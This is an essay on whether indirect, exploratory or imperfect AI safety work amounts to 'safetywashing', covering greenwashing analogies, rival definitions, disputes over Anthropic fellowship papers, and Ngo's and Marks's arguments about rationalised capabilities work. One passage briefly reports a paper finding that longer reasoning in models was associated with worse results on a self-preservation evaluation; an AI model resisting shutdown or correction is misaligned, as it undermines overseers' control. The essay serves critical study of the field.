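# Is indirect and imperfect AI safety work safetywashing? The case for the defence

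## What the charge of safetywashing says, and which work it is brought against

Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes much less than it appears to. People disagree about whether the word implies an intention to mislead. Critics have made the charge against companies, research papers, benchmarks and training programmes.

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Its researchers study how to make advanced systems act in line with human interests (alignment), how to work out what goes on inside a model (interpretability), how to test models for dangerous abilities, and how governments and companies should control the technology. In the philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field.

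Besides research, AI safety work includes field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work in the field. One well-known programme, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications rose roughly 20-fold in three years and the admission rate came close to Harvard's.

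Some critics think much of this work only resembles a contribution. Defenders answer that field-building and speculative research trained many of today's leading researchers, and that harsh standards drive away newcomers and close off research directions too soon. The argument is about both whether the work is valuable and whether the people behind it describe it accurately, and participants on both sides often answer one question when asked the other.

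### The analogy with greenwashing

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, modelled the word on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself or its products look better for the environment than they are. His opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on the preserve and, by the account Scholl relied on, many millions on television advertisements about it. He notes that the claim seems to come from a book hostile to Chevron, and that he confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist and that the numbers look plausible.

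His other example is hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. He guessed that the signs do a little net good for the environment, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. But he suspected that hotels would care less about water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron would care less about the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulation cost it less.

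As Scholl uses the word, greenwashing requires a gap between how an act looks and what it is. The act can still do some good, and nobody has to lie. In his examples, an incentive explains the gap better than concern for the environment does. Scholl grants at the outset that the hotel's sign saves water, so a manager who proves that it does hasn't answered the charge.

Scholl expected the same pattern in AI alignment. As money, attention and people flow into the field, more of those people stand to gain by making their projects look more helpful than they are. His one example is a company that had recently launched to train transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to use every API in the world. (An API lets one program operate another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the reasoning, the work would collect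 feedback about what people prefer, and people often want AI systems that can act more easily in the physical world. He guessed that the project did harm, but he had read only the company's website and hadn't talked to anyone who worked there.

One company's advertising copy is weak evidence that safetywashing was under way in 2022. But it illustrates the form safetywashing takes, because a company could make the same argument for almost any product that learns from its users.

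The word may be older than Scholl's post *Safetywashing*. A commenter recalled hearing it often, mostly on Twitter, while working on AI ethics in 2018, though Scholl had searched for it before writing and found little. The word stayed in use after the post. Another commenter, habryka, later reported using it at least once every week or two over the previous year, and other posts were still linking to Scholl's in March 2026.

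The commenter jimrandomh doubted that a smart person would believe the API company's argument as a statement of fact, and suggested that such a claim instead serves to associate the company with AI safety. Its absurdity does the company no harm unless enough people object. Politicians and the general public are easier to mislead because they pay less attention. Some researchers who build more capable systems may also use the same claims to quiet their own doubts, and this self-deception matters for everything that follows.

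Critics of the word soon noticed a weakness in the analogy with greenwashing. A hotel can read its water meter, and an outsider can estimate an oil company's emissions, but nobody can measure the risk from advanced AI in a similar way, and researchers disagree about which approaches reduce it. Anyone who accuses a project of contributing much less than it appears to must first judge how much it contributes, and that judgment may be no better founded than that of the people accused. People can then use the word to attack anyone who prefers a different approach to safety.

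Disagreement about what counts as AI safety makes this worse. Suppose a researcher finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction weak, puts her team to work on biased medical software, and calls that work AI safety. She is right under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, which holds that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that the field should adopt this conception, and that its members often talk and act as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. A reader who uses the term in that narrower way will think she is overstating what her team does. Andrew Critch, commenting under Scholl's post, proposed that people who mean the risk of human extinction or something comparable should write "existential safety". That would prevent some misunderstandings,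 but it wouldn't resolve disputes about how a project affects extinction risk.

### The work that draws the charge

Few people defend safety work that exists for the sake of publicity. The harder disputes are about indirect, exploratory or imperfect work by people who mostly mean well. One argument from August 2025 includes an example of each. It began when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended the company's fellowship programme to readers of LessWrong. He praised the skills that fellows gain and the research they produce. One reader replied that two of the papers from the latest round were not about AI safety.

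Indirect work is work that people value mainly for its second-order effects, meaning benefits that come through people, skills, norms or influence. A first-order effect is the reduction in risk from a project's own results. The Anthropic Fellows Program is an example of indirect work. When Anthropic announced the program, it aimed for every fellow to finish with a research paper in AI safety as first or joint first author. Anthropic now reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at the company.

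The programme has also produced first-order results, so the heading fits it only loosely. One fellow developed a method that learns to block whole classes of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) from only a handful of example attacks. Anthropic describes this method as a key component of the safeguards on the models it deployed under its ASL-3 security level.

Exploratory work is research that people do partly to find out whether a direction is useful. One of the two disputed papers, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, reported that reasoning models sometimes get worse at a problem when they reason about it for longer. Its section on the implications for alignment includes a test in which longer reasoning was associated with worse results on an evaluation of self-preservation. The critic pointed out that most of the rest of the paper has little to do with safety. A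 defender answered that the paper belonged to a line of research with strong ties to safety, which had started several years earlier at the research organisation FAR AI. Research often ends up somewhere other than planned. If fellows who spent months on such a project and found something interesting but off the subject published nothing, their safety observations would go unpublished too.

Imperfect work addresses part of the problem, or a weaker version of it, or advances AI capabilities along the way. The other disputed paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method for generating a training signal on tasks for which no human has labelled the right answers. Its abstract mentions improved training of frontier models as a benefit. The critic thought this about as useful for raw capability as research gets, and then went through the safety case piece by piece:

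- The paper offers better scores on a test named TruthfulQA as a gain in truthfulness. That test consists of questions on which people commonly hold misconceptions, so a model scores well by knowing the right answers. Knowing them is a capability and has little to do with honesty.
- It offers better scores on a dataset named Alpaca as a gain in helpfulness and harmlessness. Alpaca consists of ordinary instructions, nearly all of them innocuous. The paper's own sample is a request for a sudoku puzzle, and there is no reason to expect a harmful reply to that.
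- Some people defend the method as scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that know more or can do more than their supervisors. The method works by making a model's answers predict one another better, in other words by making them more coherent. Many different sets of values are coherent, including bad ones, so coherence gives no assurance that a stronger model has taken on the right values.

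The objection about coherence is the most serious, because it concerns what the method could ever achieve, while the other two concern the choice of tests. The critic added that if this counts as safety research, then so does any technique by which AI helps to train better AI. A defender who knew several of the authors guessed that both papers did more good than harm for safety. Neither the critic nor the defender measured anything. They were forecasting what the method will be good for, and imperfect work normally involves forecasts of that kind.

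### Three definitions, and a quarrel about intent

Someone in that discussion said that branding such papers as safety research was a central example of safetywashing. It then turned out that the participants had been using the word in different senses.

One of them, a defender of the programme, offered what can be called the publicity definition: a company advertises its safety because it wants good publicity. The result is no research, fake research, or safety-themed research in which few of the people involved care about existential risk, and the expected benefit for safety is minimal. This definition requires intent, and the defender thought "accidental safetywashing" made as little sense as accidental first-degree murder.

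The same person mentioned a definition of safetywashing for benchmarks, from a 2024 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. A benchmark is safetywashed if its makers advertise it as a measure of safety but its scores rise and fall with a model's general capability. A developer who tries to raise the score will mostly improve capability. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, since one can check the correlation without knowing them.

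A critic of the AI companies supplied the incentive definition, which covers people who are trying to do safety research at a company that builds advanced AI, but whose work is substantially skewed by the company's financial and reputational interests. The skew can appear as reasoning errors that favour the employer, or in the work as a whole, when those interests explain it better than a straightforward concern about risk does. The process may be subconscious and spread over many people, none of whom decides to deceive anybody. The critic admitted that this is hard to judge from outside because self-deception is deep-seated.

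The defender who knew the authors asked why the work should not simply be called bad safety research, arguing that it takes more evidence to show that a researcher is wrong because her motives have been distorted than to show only that she is wrong. The critic's comparison with scientists on a tobacco company's payroll also seemed unfair to this defender. Tobacco scientists did not usually spend years in a community devoted to the dangers of cigarettes before taking the job, whereas many supervisors of the disputed papers had come from the AI safety community. The defender added that if these people were knowingly pretending, someone among them who sincerely cared about safety would surely have resigned and said so.

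The critic replied that nobody had accused the researchers of knowingly pretending. Tobacco statisticians also trained for years under teachers who prized honesty, and their private notes would mostly show that they had persuaded themselves their work was fine. On this view, most harm of this sort comes from rationalisation, so safetywashing is normally done by researchers who have deceived themselves and only rarely by schemers. The critic added that the lack of whistleblowers proves little, because staff may have signed agreements that discourage them from speaking, and very few people spoke up about the recklessness at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, although plenty of former employees knew of it.

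In his original post, Scholl wrote that the most central examples of greenwashing involve deception, which supports the publicity definition. But he also counted as greenwashing hotel signs that sincere people put up, which supports the critic.

By the end the two sides were nearer than their tone suggested. The defender had no objection to saying that a researcher is probably wrong, is subject to various biases, and has perhaps a 10% chance of doing it deliberately. What remained was a disagreement about where to start. Should outsiders treat safety research from a leading AI company with suspicion by default, or should they assume honest error until someone shows otherwise? (What a false accusation costs is a further matter.)

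Under the incentive definition, at least, evidence could settle particular cases. Honest errors should sometimes flatter the employer and sometimes embarrass it, so a single mistaken paper cannot reveal a skew. But if nearly all the errors in a company's safety papers over several years made its products look safer or its strategy look wiser, and researchers elsewhere showed no such pattern, that would be good evidence for the charge. It would also require no access to anyone's thoughts. Nobody in the exchange had collected such evidence. The defence of honest error therefore holds for each of the two papers on its own, but the larger suspicion of a skew remains unresolved.

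### Four cases

The definitions give different verdicts on quite ordinary cases. For the hotel sign, read "environment" for "safety".

| Case | Publicity definition | Benchmark definition | Incentive definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel's towel sign | Yes, if it is mainly for show | Yes, by analogy | Yes, if the utility bill explains it |
| A sincere researcher whose work is useless | No | Only if the work is a benchmark that tracks capability | Depends on the employer and on the pattern of errors |
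| A dual-use paper that its authors openly call capabilities work | No | No | Possibly |
| A training fellowship | No, if most projects really aim at safety | No | Open |

The towel sign fits the benchmark definition fairly well. Critics call a benchmark safetywashed when its safety score goes up whenever the model gets better in general. Similarly, the number of towels that guests reuse goes up whenever the hotel saves on laundry, so a hotel that boasts of the number is boasting of its own savings. Reuse does save water, and the hotel can accurately claim that on its sign, but it would be misleading to imply that it is making a sacrifice for the planet.

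A researcher might spend three years on a protective method that turns out to protect against nothing. Her work is not a publicity stunt. If she works alone on a small grant, the incentive definition does not apply to her either, and her work is simply bad safety research. If she works at an AI company, her sincerity is no defence, because the incentive definition assumes that she is sincere. The same useless work can therefore count as safetywashing or as plain failure, depending on who paid for it and whether its mistakes favoured the funder.

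The paper that its authors call capabilities work exposes a fault in the incentive definition. A critic could say that the company's interests explain the paper better than concern about risk does, and if its authors sit on a safety team, the definition as worded might cover them. That stretches the word too far, because washing of any kind involves a false appearance, and these authors mislead no one. Any false appearance here must come from somewhere other than the paper, most likely from the programme that produced it. Someone counting up what a safety fellowship has achieved may include a paper that was openly presented as capabilities work.

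The last case is the fellowship. The defender who proposed the publicity definition estimated that at least four in six of the projects in the round aimed at safety, and would have argued for more than five in six. On this view, the definition did not apply because the mentors cared about safety and the expected effect was probably positive. That reasoning is sound for the publicity definition, but the incentive definition is harder to dismiss. Mentors at Anthropic pitch the projects, the projects follow the company's research priorities, and the company hires more than a third of the fellows. These facts show that fellows work close to the company's incentives, but not whether those incentives distort the results.

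The programme has also changed since the argument. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes it as no longer exclusively about AI safety. USC Viterbi's student notice, *apply today anthropic fellows program* (2026), lists separate tracks for safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. One could see this as diluting the programme's purpose, but it also makes the labels more accurate. An applicant who picks the machine learning systems and performance track knows what she is getting, unlike an applicant in 2025 who landed on a capabilities project under a safety heading.

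### Why a defence of value leaves the charge standing

The clearest mix-up in the 2025 exchange came when the defender considered the possibility that about one in six projects had ended up as something other than safety research and another one in six served both safety and capabilities. The defender argued that this was no cause for worry because a few big successes account for most of the value of research, projects drift, and a little spillover hardly matters when perhaps thirty times as much money goes into capabilities as into safety. The defender's answer would have been different during a ten-year pause on capabilities research.

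Another participant replied that it still felt wrong to brand the programme as AI safety. Applicants, the participant said, would want to know beforehand how likely they were to have to decide whether to refuse a project, and might otherwise be surprised by that decision.

Both can be right, because the defender argued that the mix of projects was good, while the other person asked whether applicants knew about it. Even if one project in six is the ideal proportion of stray research, an applicant who expected none has still received a wrong impression. Conversely, a company may describe a capabilities paper honestly, and the paper may still make the world more dangerous.

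Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that how work is described matters even when the work is good, because where people draw the boundaries of a discipline affects who counts as an expert in it, whom politicians consult and which research trends others take seriously. The label "AI safety" brings standing, and money from funders who want to reduce risk. If a valuable project is wrongly described as AI safety, it receives both on false grounds, and funders compare it with its rivals on the wrong basis.

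"This is AI safety research" may mean that the researchers aim to reduce harm, which on the Safety Conception is enough for the work to belong to the field. It may also mean that the work does reduce harm, or that concern about harm is the reason the work exists. The researcher with the useless method can truthfully say that she aims to reduce harm, but not that her work does so. The hotel's claim about results is true, though its claim about its reasons is doubtful. Much safetywashing, innocent or not, consists of making a weaker claim and letting the audience infer a stronger one.

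Hendrycks described a remedy for that in a comment under Scholl's post. His group had designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to attach to any paper they claim reduces existential risk from AI. Authors must explain how the paper is supposed to help and give evidence that it does more than advance capabilities.

Another commenter objected that the sheets might produce more safetywashing. In Hendrycks's own example, the sheet for a forecasting paper argued that better forecasts could help political leaders deal with the turbulence that AI creates. At that level of abstraction, the commenter said, almost any paper on AI can be made to look helpful. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI and had given it up as irrelevant to alignment. The sheets also reminded them of the ethics forms in undergraduate psychology, which students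 filled in just before the deadline and adjusted to suit whatever they already planned to do.

An employee of Hendrycks replied that without a sheet the same authors would tell funders the same story in conversation, adjusted to each listener, and nobody would have a text to argue with. The employee wanted sheets only from papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek AI safety funding, so that nobody else would feel pressure to invent a connection. This reply answers the worry about extra safetywashing fairly well. A sheet cannot make the forecasting paper useful, but it does put the paper's claim in writing, where critics can challenge it.

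Indirect work could meet the same standard fairly easily. A fellowship can say that it trains people for safety research, that a certain number of them take jobs in the field, and that some of its projects turn out not to be about safety. An outsider can check each of those statements, and the fellowship can make them without pretending that every fellow's paper lowers the risk from AI. A fellowship that claimed no more than this would answer the charge of misdescription, but it would not have shown that the training is worth its cost.

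## Can work be justified by its side benefits?

Nobody expects a course or a reading group to lower the risk from AI by itself. Anyone who wants to show that one is worth its cost has to point to second-order effects: the people it trains, the norms it spreads, the influence it brings. People defend research papers and policy jobs the same way when the results look thin. Written out, the argument runs:

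1. Second-order effects are real.
2. They can exceed first-order effects.
3. This project has them.
4. The people who did it had nothing better to do with the same time and money.

If all of that holds, the project seems to have been worth doing even though its own results came to little. But the project must also have done no harm large enough to cancel the benefits, a premise people usually leave out. A well-known example of a large side benefit turned out not to meet this condition.

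### The trainee in the European Parliament

In the comments under Scholl's post, a user named MathiasKB wrote that he had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. Looking back, he thought he had been trying to do something that looked like AI safety work, with at best a strained account of how it would lead to safer AI. He was horrified that most of the people he spoke to in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake. They told themselves that policy work is field-building, that some measure would encourage better norms, or that they were gaining skills and getting into a position of influence. MathiasKB accepted that these benefits are real and important, but he still wanted people to be very sceptical of any intervention whose first-order effects don't look promising.

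He was thinking of plastic-straw bans. People who give up straws feel that they have helped the climate, while the main causes of warming continue. In his version of safetywashing, the people doing the work are the ones who are misled.

His account of his own motives deserves some weight because it doesn't flatter him. His impression of everyone else's motives is weaker evidence because it rests on what people told him in conversation, and someone in a junior post may have better reasons than the ones she gives an acquaintance.

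The reply came from TW123, apparently Thomas Woodside, the employee of Dan Hendrycks who also defended the X-Risk Sheets. He found the rule reasonable but thought that people already applied this suspicion too liberally, because second-order effects are often very large. A billionaire was then paying for some AI safety research, and his route to doing so had been to start a cryptocurrency exchange. TW123 also rejected the comparison with straws. Anyone can do the sums and find that straws are a tiny part of the climate problem. Nobody can do the same for policy, since a more cooperative world would probably develop AI far more prudently. (He added that this didn't make policy work tractable.)

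The answer about straws partly misses MathiasKB's point. He had said that he and many people around him couldn't explain how their particular jobs would help, not that policy was a small part of the problem. The importance of a whole field is weak evidence that any particular job in it is useful. Climate policy matters enormously too, but a committee that spends a year on straws may still be wasting its time.

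TW123 made a more general point about what he called a distaste for diffuse effects, an idea from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts he wrote with Hendrycks. An effect is diffuse when it reaches the outcome through many people and many small influences, so that nobody can trace a single path from the project to the result. Safety culture is an example. Suppose the engineers at a company have come to expect that any of them may halt a launch. No single memo or training day produced that expectation, and nobody can say which accident it prevented. If we count only effects with a traceable path, the culture is worth nothing, which is plainly wrong.

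So it would be a mistake to demand a traceable mechanism for every project. But diffuse effects are easy to claim because they are hard to trace, and a project that has none looks much like one that has many. Comparing groups can partly solve this problem. Doctors usually can't say which smoker's cancer came from cigarettes, but cancer rates are clearly higher among smokers than non-smokers. Similarly, one could survey a company's staff before and after a change in training, or count how often they report near misses. If a diffuse effect never shows up in any group, however large, we have no reason to believe in it.

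### What became of the billionaire

The exchange was FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, a few months after TW123 wrote. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The grants stopped, and researchers who had planned around them had to look for other funding.

This doesn't refute the claim about size. FTX had nothing to do with AI, yet it moved a lot of money into safety research and its failure did a lot of damage, so its indirect effects were large in both directions. But TW123's argument depends on the effects being good as well as large. Anyone who added up FTX's side benefits in the summer of 2022 would have counted the grants and left out the customers' losses, because the fraud was still secret.

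The example is also subject to selection bias. Many people start companies hoping to give the profits away, and very few become billionaires. The example shows that a side benefit can be enormous, but it gives no reason to expect one from an ordinary traineeship.

Estimates for ordinary projects are unreliable even when everyone is honest. Suppose the organiser of a course with 50 participants thinks each has a 2% chance of becoming a good safety researcher who would otherwise have done something else, while a sceptic puts the chance at 0.2%. The organiser then expects the course to produce one extra researcher on average, ten times as many as the sceptic expects. The chance that it produces none is about 36% if the organiser is right (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times) and about 90% if the sceptic is right. Producing none would therefore favour the sceptic's estimate by a factor of only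 two and a half, so the organiser could reasonably run the course again, and could continue for years without lying to anyone.

### Whether this project has them, and what else people could have done

MathiasKB's rule suits some kinds of work better than others. A course has hardly any first-order effects and isn't meant to have them, so even a good one would fail his test. People who write a policy brief or a research paper usually expect the work itself to help. If it doesn't, and they then say the real point was to build skills and relationships, the timing of this new justification is suspicious. It could still be true, but someone who set out to train policy analysts would probably have chosen assignments with quick feedback and a good supervisor over drafting an amendment that nobody reads.

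Poor direct results are also some evidence of poor indirect ones, at least where trainees are supposed to learn by doing the work, because a trainee who spends two years on a pointless project may mostly learn how to do pointless work.

The premise that nothing better was available gets the least attention, though the people concerned are often well placed to judge it. MathiasKB could have kept a well-paid job and donated part of the salary. A commenter on *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, gives a more detailed case. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had been working on AI control, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it has bad goals. It had reasons specific to Redwood and to the strategic situation at the time. Many junior people took up the topic without understanding those reasons and, in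 the commenter's opinion, more or less wasted their time. They could have spent six weeks reading Redwood's posts and writing down their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments for AI companies to run internally, and Redwood could have passed on the good ones. Instead, small grants and training programmes pushed them to start building something on the third day.

This is one person's view of other people's work, and the alternative might also have gone badly. But it is the right kind of comparison, because it is between what they did and something else the same people could have done in the same eight weeks. The usual consolation, that at least they learned a lot, is much weaker if they would also have learned a lot from the alternative.

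### Ngo's charge of rationalisation

Ngo thinks that arguing from distant consequences has done lasting damage to the field. A project can affect the future in many ways, and the past could have gone many ways without it, so people can focus on the scenarios that suit them. They may do this because they stand to gain money or prestige, or because they have a strong need to make a difference. On this account, the argument from side benefits mostly lets people do what they already wanted to do.

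One of Ngo's cases is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman was working on it when Ngo joined the company in 2021, and Ngo remembers him arguing that it was alignment work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment found this convincing enough to join the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a researcher from the WebGPT team described to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Ngo counts ChatGPT's launch among the events that did most to accelerate AI.

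A second case concerns what people in the field call an overhang. If the world has far more computing power than AI developers use, a new method could scale up suddenly and dangerously. Some people concluded that it is safer to make progress early and use up the spare computing power. That follows only if something else will hold progress back later. Ngo noticed that people tended to find this limiting factor in whatever they weren't speeding up themselves, a pattern he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps". He quotes Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, defending early investment in one place and early spending on large training runs in another. Meanwhile, safety advocates in Washington worked on getting visas for AI researchers. Each of them could assume that some other shortage would slow progress, but the more inputs they helped increase, the fewer shortages remained.

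The overhang case is better evidence than the WebGPT case because readers can check it without guessing at anyone's motives. They can compare the justifications to see whether all of them could be true together. Each may look sensible by itself even when the whole set depends on a limit on the pace of AI development that nobody has kept in place.

Ngo also criticises himself. He joined OpenAI in large part for prestige and closeness to power. He accepted the claim by Sam Altman, its chief executive, that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories. Those factories would have added to the computing power that was supposed to be the danger. Ngo blames the wider community too, for being so charitable and so afraid of criticising powerful people that it never established who was reasoning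 honestly.

He compares arguments about marginal impact to the familiar promise of a fund manager who says that shares are in a bubble, but that he will invest your money while they rise and sell before they fall. The manager might succeed, but most people who believe they can do this are wrong, and in the meantime their buying inflates the bubble.

Much of this history rests on Ngo's recollections and his reading of other people's motives. After readers produced further evidence, he withdrew one accusation, that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale. A person can also want a conclusion for bad reasons and still be right, which Ngo doesn't deny. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He objects to giving much power to people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals,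 or to communities that let them carry on.

A comment by Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, strengthens the charge. Early in 2023 the group's members discussed how to get more out of existing language models, for instance by letting a model write down its thoughts as people do on paper. They saw that these ideas would advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and went on with theory. According to Kulveit, almost nobody gives people credit for steps they didn't take. The group had trouble keeping staff and finding money for some years, though its funding grew in 2026.

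A count of side benefits will be biased toward action even if everyone reports honestly. People who do things gain training, contacts and influence, while restraint leaves hardly any record. If we judge projects by their visible results, we'll usually prefer the more active ones.

### The reply from Anthropic

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team (called Cognitive Oversight in his MATS profile), answered Ngo at length. He called himself a central example of the people Ngo would want to persuade to do something else. He summarised the case for changing his career as an argument that he follows much the same policy as Christiano and others whom Ngo criticises, that those people made things worse, and that he should therefore follow a different policy.

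Marks accepted the comparison. When he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. He also accepted that the conclusion would follow, and promised not to argue that this time is different. But he disputed whether those people had made things worse. Ngo had listed many ways in which alignment research made AI products more valuable and so attracted investment, but had more or less assumed that the benefits were close to nothing.

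As Marks sees it, some acceleration is close to inevitable. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so anyone who gets better at fixing them will also help to sell the product. And he could imagine a considerably worse present:

- Current models are able to cause a great deal of havoc, and mostly they don't, partly because they refrain and partly because of safeguards.
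- They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. They might have lacked this.
- They give some help with tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaved. They might have been excellent at making money and useless for this.

He thought building AI from language models had probably contributed to all of these. In retrospect, he too found the arguments about overhang bad or half-baked, and he gave them up.

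Ngo replied that such an analysis would require comparing what happened with imaginary histories, which nobody can do reliably. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of that to luck and warned against moving from "things are going better than expected" to "our strategy is good". Marks agreed that the distinction matters.

Marks is right that listing a body of work's drawbacks isn't enough to condemn it. Alignment research helped to sell AI products, but that is weak evidence against it if any success at alignment would have done the same. His own list of benefits needs the same scrutiny, however. To credit safety researchers with the fact that models mostly don't cause havoc, he would have to show that the companies wouldn't have achieved this without them.

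Another commenter, Raemon, gave reasons to doubt that. A company has a strong incentive to solve a problem that its staff and customers can easily see, so it will solve it sooner or later. If safety researchers solve it early, the world gains no extra time to use the solution, because the company reaches the next stage sooner. The researchers might have spent those years on harder problems with no commercial value. Someone in the thread objected to the strong form of this argument. A problem can be visible enough for a company to work on it but not visible enough for the world to pause until it is solved, so early work may still add something. The same person accepted a weaker form, that work on obvious problems makes less difference than one would naively expect. The weaker form seems right, and it reduces the weight of Marks's list but doesn't eliminate it.

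If Ngo is right that nobody can reliably make these comparisons, his scepticism applies to claims of harm as much as to claims of benefit. But someone who cites a side benefit when asking for a grant, or for the standing that comes with the label "AI safety", should still be able to support that claim. If she can't, a critic's inability to disprove it does little to help her.

### Ways to check a claimed side benefit

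Anyone defending work by its side benefits should judge the harms and the benefits by the same assumption about what would have happened otherwise. People in this debate often excuse a harm by saying that someone else would have done it anyway, and then take full credit for the good. A commenter on *What just happened?* called this a kind of accounting fraud. If another company would have released a chatbot a few months later, the harm of releasing one is smaller than it looks, but so is the benefit of having researchers who gained experience by building it.

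Another way to check a defence by side benefits is to apply the reasons given for a project to one that everybody considers worthless. If they fit equally well, they don't support the original project. For example, "The participants gained skills, met people in the field and are now better placed to have influence" could be said of nearly any job in Brussels. The check is borrowed from a study of saliency maps, pictures that supposedly show which parts of an image a neural network relied on to classify it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied the technique to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked about as convincing as those from trained networks.

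The X-Risk Sheets work differently, by making authors state their claims in writing. TW123 answered the worry that authors would merely tick the boxes by pointing out that everyone gets the same questions, so authors can't discuss only the points that favour them. If their paper is mainly about capabilities, they must either admit it or invent a strained argument that others can criticise. He conceded that no sheet would help if funders checked only whether it was filled in.

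That answer works well for papers but less well for indirect work. Readers can check the sheet against the paper. But if the claim is that a project will train future researchers, the evidence is what those people do two years later, which a form submitted with the paper can't include. A sheet for claims about indirect benefits would need a second page, which somebody fills in after a date set at the start.

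Benchmarks can be checked numerically. In *Safetywashing*, the source of the benchmark definition, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of ability into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score across models. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which drew criticism as a measure of honesty in the argument over the fellowship papers.

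If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, a linear relation with capability accounts for about 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in scores between models. The quality that the benchmark measures may still matter a great deal, but it tends to improve without anyone working on safety, so progress on it is poor evidence that safety researchers contributed. A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular method raised a score, since that method might have improved honesty without changing ability.

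The study does not directly address courses or careers, but it is worth asking whether their measures of success would have improved anyway. If a university group's membership doubled while interest in AI doubled on every campus, its growth reflects that wider trend.

Ngo wants people who make complicated decisions to state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. Later, they should either acknowledge that events have disproved those beliefs or announce that they now rely on different ones. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody is answerable for a group's statement. For example, he says that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders would have found it much easier to respond when the company began to push the frontier.

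Ngo also wants public retrospectives, which have had mixed results so far. Christiano has published his reasons for working on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer). Ngo gives him some credit for this but finds the arguments defensive. Marks thought Christiano's defence of his past work looked mostly solid. So a retrospective doesn't end an argument between informed people, but it gives them specific claims to argue about, such as whether ChatGPT would have succeeded nearly as well without RLHF, which is better than arguing about someone's character.

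Marks's own test is to ask how he would feel if his research became public. If it would be good for all AI developers to know about it, he probably wasn't doing it mainly to help Anthropic beat them. He admitted that he publishes less than he used to and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull, and some involves proprietary details. Some would make models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to fight colleagues who worry about helping competitors.

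The test detects little besides favouritism towards an employer. A researcher could sincerely want every developer to have a method that makes all their models more dangerous. Marks recognised this limit. Christiano published the work that Ngo criticises him for, but Marks granted that he and Christiano could both still be rationalising in other ways.

For indirect work such as a course, which has no results to publish, the question becomes whether the organisers would be pleased if fifty other groups copied it and gave the same reasons. This is close to Ngo's own advice to choose as if on behalf of many more people than yourself. The first course in a city may fill a gap. By the fiftieth, the same teachers are probably competing for the same students, and a lot of people's time is going into courses because of a justification that sounded fine for one.

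### A reading group with an end date

These checks are easier to understand in a small case, such as a reading group. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a meaningful intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, pair it with a task whose results keep them from fooling themselves, and limit the time they spend on open-ended exploration. The advice was meant for people who study the insides of neural networks, but it suits a reading group well.

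Suppose a student wants to start a reading group in which twelve people meet on ten evenings to discuss AI safety papers. She needs an aim that the group could fail to meet. Building a community is too weak an aim, because any twelve people who keep attending are a community of sorts. She decides instead that, by the end, at least four of the twelve should be clearly better at finding real weaknesses in a safety paper they haven't seen before.

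To measure improvement, each member writes a one-page critique of an unfamiliar paper in the first week and another in the last. A researcher from outside the group marks all 24 pages on a five-point scale, without knowing who wrote them or when. Half the members critique paper A first and paper B last, and the other half do the reverse, so that an easier paper isn't mistaken for improvement. The organiser also writes down a date for deciding whether to continue, which is the Friday after the tenth meeting. The group ends if fewer than four members' scores have risen by at least a full point.

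She would also like to know whether the group affects careers. If 24 people apply, she can draw lots for the twelve places, send the others the reading list, and ask everyone six months later whether they have started a safety project. Suppose four members have, and only one of the others. If the group had no effect and the same five people would have started projects anyway, the draw alone would put at least four of them in the group about 16% of the time, and all five nearly 2% of the time. One reading group can't show much about careers unless its effect is huge, so she should either say so before she starts or pool her figures with groups at other universities that use the same questions.

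The members could also spend their time on something else. Ten evenings, each with an hour's discussion and two hours' reading, take 30 hours per member, or 360 hours for the group. In 30 hours, a student with some programming experience might try to reproduce one published result. If the organiser thinks this would teach people more, she should do that instead. If she can't decide, she could assign six people to each activity and compare their critiques, though with groups this small she could detect only a large difference.

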